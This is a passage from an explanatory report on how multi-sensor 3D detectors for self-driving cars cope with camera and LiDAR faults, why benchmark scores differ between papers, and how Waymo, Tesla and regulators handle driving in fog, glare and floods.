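All three start with settings that leave the grid almost unchanged, so the detector begins training with nearly its original accuracy. Camera faults and LiDAR faults each occurred in 30% of the training examples, independently of each other, which left 49% of the examples clean. The table shows results for six of the eight kinds of fault in training, at the strongest level:

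| Fault | BEVFusion | With the stabilizer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.2 | 69.5 |
| No cameras | 62.6 | 63.8 |
| Darkness | 58.8 | 63.2 |
| Rain on the lenses | 60.0 | 63.6 |
| 90° of LiDAR missing | 54.7 | 56.9 |
| LiDAR beams missing | 12.1 | 17.5 |
| LiDAR misaligned | 46.8 | 47.5 |

The stabilizer adds 5.7 milliseconds to BEVFusion's 70.9. It helps most when the images are damaged and does little when the LiDAR is damaged. The paper has no test with the LiDAR missing completely. In simulated fog, which was not among the training faults, the stabilizer raised the score from 54.1 to 67.9, but one of the training faults, simulated rain on the lenses, included a similar haze.

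Dong and colleagues also tested the stabilizer, without further training, on 200 frames from their own vehicle, which has one front camera and a 32-beam LiDAR. It raised BEVFusion's score from 32.9 to 35.3 by day and from 24.1 to 29.2 at night. The sample is small, but the gain at night is close to the gain in simulated darkness.

Boundary Feature Repair (BFR), from September 2026, corrects each sensor's features before the merge. For the camera, Thai and colleagues use

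C′ = C + γ · R(C)

C is the set of image features that the fusion layers normally receive, R is a small network of three convolutions, and γ is a list of scale factors, one per channel. Because γ starts at zero, the repaired detector produces exactly the same boxes as the original before training. For LiDAR, BFR computes alternative versions of the features from the same scan and adds a weighted mixture of their differences from the original features.

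On KITTI-C, the camera repair raised the AP of the fusion detector Focals Conv from 45.08 to 61.25 in fog and from 34.56 to 54.65 in snow, with almost no change on clean data. SECOND, which doesn't use a camera, scores 74.10 in the same fog and 52.34 in the same snow, so in that fog ignoring the camera would still work better than repairing its features.

Thai and colleagues also attached BFR to MoME. The full version, with both repairs, did not help when a sensor was missing. The score fell from 42.4 to 42.1 without LiDAR and stayed at 63.2 without cameras, and Thai and colleagues don't claim that BFR can replace a missing sensor. The full version did help when a sensor still supplied some useful data, raising the score from 48.2 to 50.5 with the 120-degree LiDAR view and from 60.2 to 66.8 in simulated sunlight. The score on clean data fell from 71.2 to 70.7, and the running time rose by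 5.8 milliseconds.

A repair network can use recent frames to fill in missing information. *ModalPatch* (2026), as Thai and colleagues describe it, also leaves the detector frozen and predicts the features of a temporarily missing sensor from earlier frames. That could bridge a brief dropout, but the prediction goes out of date as road users move.

### How they compare with a single-sensor detector

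| Detector | Both sensors | No LiDAR | No cameras | Added time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaBEV | 68.0 | 39.0 | 63.6 | not reported |
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 35.0 | 58.2 | not comparable |
| SB-BEVFusion | 67.4 | 20.0 | 64.5 | not reported |
| MoME | 71.2 | 42.5 | 63.6 | 4 ms |
| ReliFusion | 70.6 | 24.6 | not tested | not reported |
| SARFusion | 71.1 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
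| BEVFusion with the stabilizer | 69.5 | not tested | 63.8 | 5.7 ms |
| MoME with BFR | 70.7 | 42.1 | 63.2 | 5.8 ms |
| Detector built for the surviving sensor | – | 55.0 | about 65 | – |

The loss of the cameras is a nearly solved problem. Every detector with a camera-loss score is within two points of the LiDAR-only version of TransFusion, except UniBEV, which was trained at a disadvantage.

When the LiDAR is lost, MoME has the best score in the table, but it is 12.5 points below StreamPETR, a camera-only detector. MoME also scores lower than StreamPETR when the LiDAR still covers the front 120 degrees (50.6 against 55.0), so switching to StreamPETR would be better on average even then, though not necessarily for objects straight ahead.

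Part of the 12.5-point gap has little to do with redundancy. StreamPETR uses earlier frames, and the component tests of ReliFusion suggest that earlier frames also help a fusion detector's camera branch, so giving MoME's camera expert a few past images might narrow the gap. It is unclear how much harm dropout training itself does. UniBEV's gap of 1.9 points to its own camera-only version suggests that it does little, but MetaBEV's ten-point gap suggests the opposite.

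### When the sensor sends wrong data

MetaBEV, UniBEV and SB-BEVFusion rely on other software to work out which sensor is missing and leave it out of the merge. A simple timer can detect when a sensor has stopped sending data, whereas it is much harder to detect a sensor whose data is damaged but still plausible.

In Essl and colleagues' tests, UniBEV scored 39.8 NDS with both sensors under the most severe beam loss, but 42.4 with no LiDAR at all. The few remaining beams lowered its score, and UniBEV has no mechanism for dropping them. SB-BEVFusion scored higher with the remaining beams than with no LiDAR (31.9 NDS against 24.4), mainly because its camera branch is so weak.

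MoME, SARFusion and ReliFusion use the features to estimate which sensor to rely on, and this should help when the data is damaged. The hardest test is LiDAR crosstalk, in which pulses from other LiDARs create false points. When Thai and colleagues applied it to MoME at the second of five strengths, the score fell from 71.2 to 10.8. MoME scored 42.4 with the LiDAR removed, so a router that detected the crosstalk and sent the queries to the camera expert would have lost much less. BFR raised the score under crosstalk to only 16.3.

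Crosstalk doesn't make every detector fail. BEVFusion's published score under crosstalk is 67.3, though software differences could explain part of its gap with MoME. MoME's router was trained only on intact and missing sensors, not on scans full of false points.

The stabilizer's reliability estimate has a related weakness. Its training target compares the number of laser points in a cell before and after the fault and is capped at 1, so a cell that gains false points counts as fully reliable. The eight training faults remove or move points or damage images, but none adds false points.

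Old data may be the hardest case for these estimates, because a frozen scan looks normal and a network that uses only the current features cannot tell that it is out of date. When most frames were frozen, SB-BEVFusion scored 47.1 NDS and BEVFusion 46.8. A simple comparison of consecutive scans would detect this fault more reliably than a learned estimate.

### Why scores from different papers don't match

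Two of these papers test the same published detectors with some of the LiDAR beams removed. Park and colleagues keep four of 32 beams. Dong and colleagues list four in their settings but eight in their results table.

| Detector | Clean, Park | Clean, Dong | Few beams, Park | Few beams, Dong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoME | 71.2 | 72.1 | 55.0 | 23.1 |
| CMT | 70.3 | 70.1 | 54.9 | 32.6 |
| SparseFusion | 71.0 | 70.5 | 49.8 | 5.2 |
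| BEVFusion (MIT) | 68.5 | 69.2 | 46.4 | 12.1 |
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 65.3 | 45.1 | 25.6 |

The two papers' clean scores agree to within about a point, but their scores with few beams differ by 20 to 45 points, and the detectors rank in a different order. UniBEV is last in one test and second in the other. Neither paper explains the difference. The tests may differ in how many LiDAR scans they thin, since nuScenes detectors combine about ten. If a test thins only the newest scan, the other nine still supply plenty of points, but if it thins all ten, most of the points are lost.

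Copying scores between papers can introduce errors. SARFusion's table gives CMT 61.4 in fog and 66.3 in sunlight, while Park and colleagues give it 66.3 in fog and 63.6 in sunlight. Some of the values are probably in the wrong columns. If CMT's fog score is 66.3, SARFusion's lead over it in fog would be 2.9 points instead of the claimed 7.8. SARFusion's table also leaves out MoME, which scores 67.9 in Park and colleagues' version of the fog test, 1.3 points below SARFusion.

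Ratios that divide the damaged score by the clean score can also mislead, because a lower clean score raises them. Park and colleagues' version with three experts and no router scores 113% of its clean mAP under faults, but only because its clean score is low, at 33.4. The same effect inflates BFR's result on MoME, where the ratio rose from 80.1% to 81.4% but about half of the increase comes from a drop in the clean score.

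## Robotaxis and driver assistance in poor visibility

Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers without a human driver and use cameras, LiDAR and radar. Tesla's cars rely on cameras alone. Tesla's driver assistance software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and take over when it fails. Neither company has published AP scores for its software with a sensor missing or blinded, so the evidence about these vehicles comes from recalls, a federal investigation and the companies' own announcements.

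### Why benchmark scores don't transfer directly

KITTI's licence allows only non-commercial use, so a carmaker can't train a product on it. Companies train on their own recordings, which outsiders can't use to check the results. Their hardware also differs from KITTI's. The sensor counts for Waymo's sixth-generation system come from Waymo (2024) and the camera resolution from Waymo (2026).

| | KITTI's car | Waymo's sixth generation |
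|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 4, all facing forward | 13, all around |
| LiDARs | 1 | 4 |
| Radars | 0 | 6 |
| Camera resolution | about 0.5 megapixels after cropping | 17 megapixels |
| Range | cars count towards the moderate score up to about 43 m | up to 500 m |

The fields of view of Waymo's sensors overlap, so a muddy lens removes less than it would on KITTI's car.

A vehicle on the road also tracks objects from frame to frame, while an AP score treats each frame separately and can be the same whether a detector's misses are scattered or consecutive. Suppose a detector misses a car ahead in 30% of frames. If the misses are unrelated, the chance of missing five given frames in a row (half a second at ten frames a second) is 0.24%, and the tracker easily fills the gaps. If a low sun causes the misses, they come one after another, and the car may stay undetected until it is too late to brake.

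Maps also help by giving the positions of lanes and kerbs covered by snow, but they don't show new obstacles, such as a car that has just broken down.

### Detecting the problem, slowing down and stopping

A vehicle whose sensing degrades should detect the problem, restrict what it does, and then hand over to a driver or stop somewhere safe. Detecting the problem is the hard part, because a foggy image still arrives on time and may look like an empty road.

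A classifier that detects fog or glare will also make mistakes, and because bad visibility is rare, most of its alarms may be false. Suppose fog or glare affects one minute of driving in a thousand, and the classifier flags 99% of those minutes along with 1% of the clear ones. In 100,000 minutes, it raises 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones. Drivers who get about ten false alarms for every real one will learn to ignore the alarms. Engineers can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but then the classifier misses more fog and glare.

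With a second type of sensor, it is easier to check whether either is working properly. If the LiDAR returns a van-sized cluster of points where the camera's detector reports nothing, the software can flag that one of them may be wrong. A camera-only vehicle has to judge the quality of its images from the images alone.

The next step is to slow down until the vehicle can stop within the distance it can see. With a one-second delay and braking at a constant rate a, the stopping distance from speed v is v + v² / (2a). The table uses 4 m/s², half the rate of a hard stop on dry asphalt. *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) gives the same figure for the emergency fallback in the UN's new rules for automated driving.

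| Distance at which the vehicle detects a stationary car | Highest speed from which it can stop in time |
|---|---|
| 100 m | 88 km/h |
| 50 m | 59 km/h |
| 25 m | 39 km/h |

The last row is about the limit that Bijelic and colleagues reported for LiDAR in dense fog.

If a driver needs five seconds to look up and understand the scene before taking over, the car travels 139 m at 100 km/h, so the alert has to come while visibility is still falling. A robotaxi has no driver to alert, so it has to pull over or stop, and stopping in a traffic lane in fog endangers the cars behind.

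### What the rules require

UN Regulation 157 covers Automated Lane Keeping Systems, which drive a car in its lane while the driver does something else. The introduction to the regulation, which MarkLines reproduces, requires an active system to "manage all situations including failures". The system must hand control back to the driver safely and be able to stop the car if the driver doesn't respond. When it signals the driver to take over, it must also switch off any film or other distraction on the car's own displays.

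UN R157 has been in force since 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the UN treaty record. Amendments in force since January 2023 (listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*) raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added provisions on the minimal risk manoeuvre, the stop a vehicle makes when nobody takes over.

Systems such as FSD (Supervised) belong to a lower category, SAE level 2 or partial automation. A separate UN regulation for these systems, available on EUR-Lex, leaves the driver responsible for supervising the system and the surroundings, so the driver must take over if the system fails.

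A broader regulation for fully self-driving vehicles, number 185, followed on 24 June 2026. Manufacturers must show that their system is at least as safe as a competent human driver, and must monitor and report on it once it is on the road (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). If the system can't continue, it must fall back to a "mitigated risk condition", which in practice is usually a stop.

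Sources disagree on when the new regulation takes effect. Connected Automated Driving expected it around early August, but CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* reports that the secretary of the UN working group told AFP it would be January 2027. January is more plausible, because Regulation 157 also dates from a 24 June and took seven months to enter into force. On that schedule, the new rules are not yet binding in December 2026.

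In April 2026, SAE, the engineering body that defined the levels of driving automation, found a gap in the draft. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* (2026), manufacturers would have to report a vehicle that failed to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not one that reached it by stopping in a dangerous place. A robotaxi that stopped in the middle of a foggy motorway could therefore count as having reached that condition and go unreported.

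The United States endorsed the new rules but isn't party to the agreement under which countries approve vehicles by UN regulations. Its regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), investigates suspected defects, and manufacturers recall vehicles to fix them. Waymo and Tesla have both been through parts of this process.

### Waymo: clean sensors and weather limits

Waymo first tries to keep its sensors working. *A fog blog* (2021) describes water-repellent films, shaped airflow, puffs of air and wipers that keep droplets and dirt off them. *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) also describes heating elements, so that a vehicle can carry on "without needing to pull over".

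Waymo's vehicles also use their sensors to classify weather conditions, partly from raindrops on the sensor windows (Waymo, 2022). When a vehicle detects low traction, it reduces its speed, acceleration and braking, and shares its measurements with the other vehicles in the city.

Waymo also uses local conditions to decide when its vehicles may operate, but its 2025 post gives no visibility or snowfall thresholds. By then Waymo had tens of thousands of miles of experience in snow, compared with more than 100 million driverless miles overall. Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University pointed out that partly covered signs and lane markings could confuse robotaxis that hadn't trained on them, according to SlashGear's *Waymo's Next Big Test Is Coming*, and clean sensors don't solve that problem.

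In the clearest weather-related failure, on 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle detected water on a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit, slowed down and drove on. As a result, Waymo recalled all 3,791 of its driving systems in vehicles capable of driverless operation (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026).

As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather-based controls and map changes that same day to keep its vehicles away from fast roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. A month later, on 20 May, another empty vehicle got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta during a storm. TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that Waymo then stopped service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, having already paused it in San Antonio. Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*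 adds Nashville. The restrictions evidently depended on predicting where the water would be, and Waymo suspended service when those predictions weren't good enough.

A better score on KITTI-C would not have prevented the April incident, because the vehicle detected the water but did not stop for it. Judging whether a flood is passable is also difficult, since neither a camera nor a LiDAR can easily measure the depth of muddy water. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the recall report in May.

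Waymo's later recalls have less to do with weather. In June, it recalled 3,871 systems because vehicles could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists giving hazards the wrong priority and "failing to recognize the construction zone" as possible causes. The second is a perception failure. In November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles twice in one day because they had entered closed freeway lanes and had not stayed stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

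None of these recalls, as described, involves a failed sensor or fog. That could be because Waymo's redundant sensors work or because Waymo mostly keeps its vehicles out of the worst weather, and the recalls aren't enough to determine which.

### Tesla: nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021. To compensate, it developed software that is supposed to notice when the cameras can't see well and warn the driver. NHTSA opened an investigation of that software on 17 October 2024, after four reported crashes. By the time it finished the first phase, in March 2026, it had nine crashes, in which one person died and one suffered injuries. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) sets out the findings:

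- In the crashes it reviewed, FSD either failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before the impact.
- Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar conditions. In each of those, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.
- Tesla started work on an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

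The last finding leaves six crashes that, by Tesla's own reckoning, the update would probably not have changed.

NHTSA then moved the case to an engineering analysis, which it estimates covers 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2,410,002 in the first phase (NHTSA, 2026). An engineering analysis is the last stage before the regulator closes a case or pushes for a recall, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese technology report.

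### What the regulator asked Tesla

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Many concern the steps of a proper fallback. For each kind of poor visibility, Tesla must state how long FSD takes to recognise the condition after it comes into view, how long FSD then takes to decide whether to stay engaged, when it alerts the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages. Tesla must also describe any braking or steering before the handover and list the conditions that FSD can't recognise.

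The answers to other requests would form something close to a robustness benchmark. NHTSA asks for the maximum distances at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks for the counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses for two versions of the software that detects degraded cameras, along with their thresholds and any later changes to them. A separate request covers updates that reduced false braking and how much they increased missed detections, the same trade-off as in the 1% example above.

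In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asked Tesla to explain the change and provide any tests of whether drivers still noticed the alert. Tesla may have wanted to spare drivers needless alarms, but a yellow message without a chime is a weak signal for someone who has to take over within seconds.

The regulator also asked about an internal document that Tesla had already submitted, titled "Radar Saves Us", and requested the related messages and test records. It considers the document relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. The document isn't public, and its argument is unknown. In another request, the regulator listed public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, including "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions", and asked whether each is accurate.

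Tesla had to answer by 12 August 2026 or face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day. The investigation has no announced outcome. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an AI-generated column on a Chinese news site, still described it as ongoing on 5 December. The column also reports that version 15 of FSD, released in November, controls speed better in bad weather. That would help with the second step of a fallback, but only if the software first recognises the bad weather.

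Poor visibility matters more now that Tesla operates cars with no driver to warn. On 3 September 2026 it began commercial service in Austin with a few Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla certified the car under existing safety standards (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The audit does not address the car's perception in fog.

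### The dispute over LiDAR

Waymo argues that safe driving software needs "equally resilient inputs". In a February 2026 post, it says that LiDAR and radar maintain perception when a camera's view is limited, that LiDAR supplies its own light on dark roads, and that radar measures distance and speed in all weather. It also says that LiDAR and radar have become much cheaper, which weakens the cost argument for leaving them out.

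Tesla's best argument is that more sensors can make a system worse. According to 试驾备忘录, Musk argues that conflicting sensor readings confuse the software and that radar lowers its effective signal-to-noise ratio. Tesla developed its own high-precision radar, fitted it to some Model S and Model X cars, and then dropped it. It relies instead on training its camera software with data from its very large fleet.

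Research on fusion supports part of this by showing that conflicting sensors do confuse detectors. Focals Conv, a fusion detector, scored far below the LiDAR-only SECOND in KITTI-C's simulated snow, and Bijelic and colleagues' simple fusion detectors scored below a camera-only detector in real fog.

But Bijelic and colleagues' entropy-weighted detector outperformed the camera alone in the same fog. The confusion between sensors comes from how engineers merge the data and train the detector, and they can reduce it. Removing the second sensor avoids the conflict, but the system can then no longer use it to detect a problem with the first.

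Musk seems to have accepted part of this in private. He reportedly wrote that high-resolution radar combined with vision would be better than vision alone, but that no good enough radar was available, according to 快科技, which cites the news site Electrek. Waymo's imaging radar suggests that good enough radar is now possible, at least for a company willing to build its own.

The nine Tesla crashes support sensor redundancy in general more strongly than they support LiDAR. LiDAR would probably have helped in glare, since it doesn't need sunlight to detect a car. In fog and dust it loses much of its range, and radar is the better backup. Tesla's cars had radar until 2021, so the most relevant comparison is between its cars before and after the radar was removed. NHTSA has asked for any such comparison, and for tests in poor visibility from before and after the removal.

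### What crash data can and can't settle

The nine crashes show that FSD can fail to warn a driver in time, but not how often this happens. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA thinks this may have led to under-reporting. Even if the count were complete, nine crashes would be statistically compatible with a true average of about four to 17 over the same driving.

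Public filings also leave out details. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* that after a Tesla crossed a median on Route 55 in New Jersey and killed a man, the company confirmed in its filing that driver assistance was engaged but redacted other information. Without the speed, the alerts and the state of the cameras, nobody outside Tesla or NHTSA can tell whether poor visibility contributed to a crash.

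Comparing Tesla's and Waymo's crash rates wouldn't show whether LiDAR makes driving safer either. Tesla's FSD has a human driver who prevents some crashes, while Waymo's vehicles have no driver. The two also drive on different roads, and Waymo pauses service in storms, when many Tesla owners still have to drive. A lower crash rate for Waymo could reflect its sensors, maps, software or avoidance of storms.

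Dense fog is so rare that even Waymo's mileage is too small to measure how safely its vehicles drive in it. Bijelic and colleagues cite an estimate that thick fog makes up 0.01% of driving. At that rate, Waymo's nearly 200 million driverless miles would include about 20,000 miles of thick fog, even if the company never paused service. Vehicles that averaged one serious crash every 100,000 miles in fog would still have about an 80% chance of covering that distance without one.

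A fair comparison would need crashes per mile in similar visibility for cars with and without the extra sensors. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage since July 2024 in each driving mode, including FSD and manual driving. The data would supply the missing mileage, but not how much of it was driven in fog.
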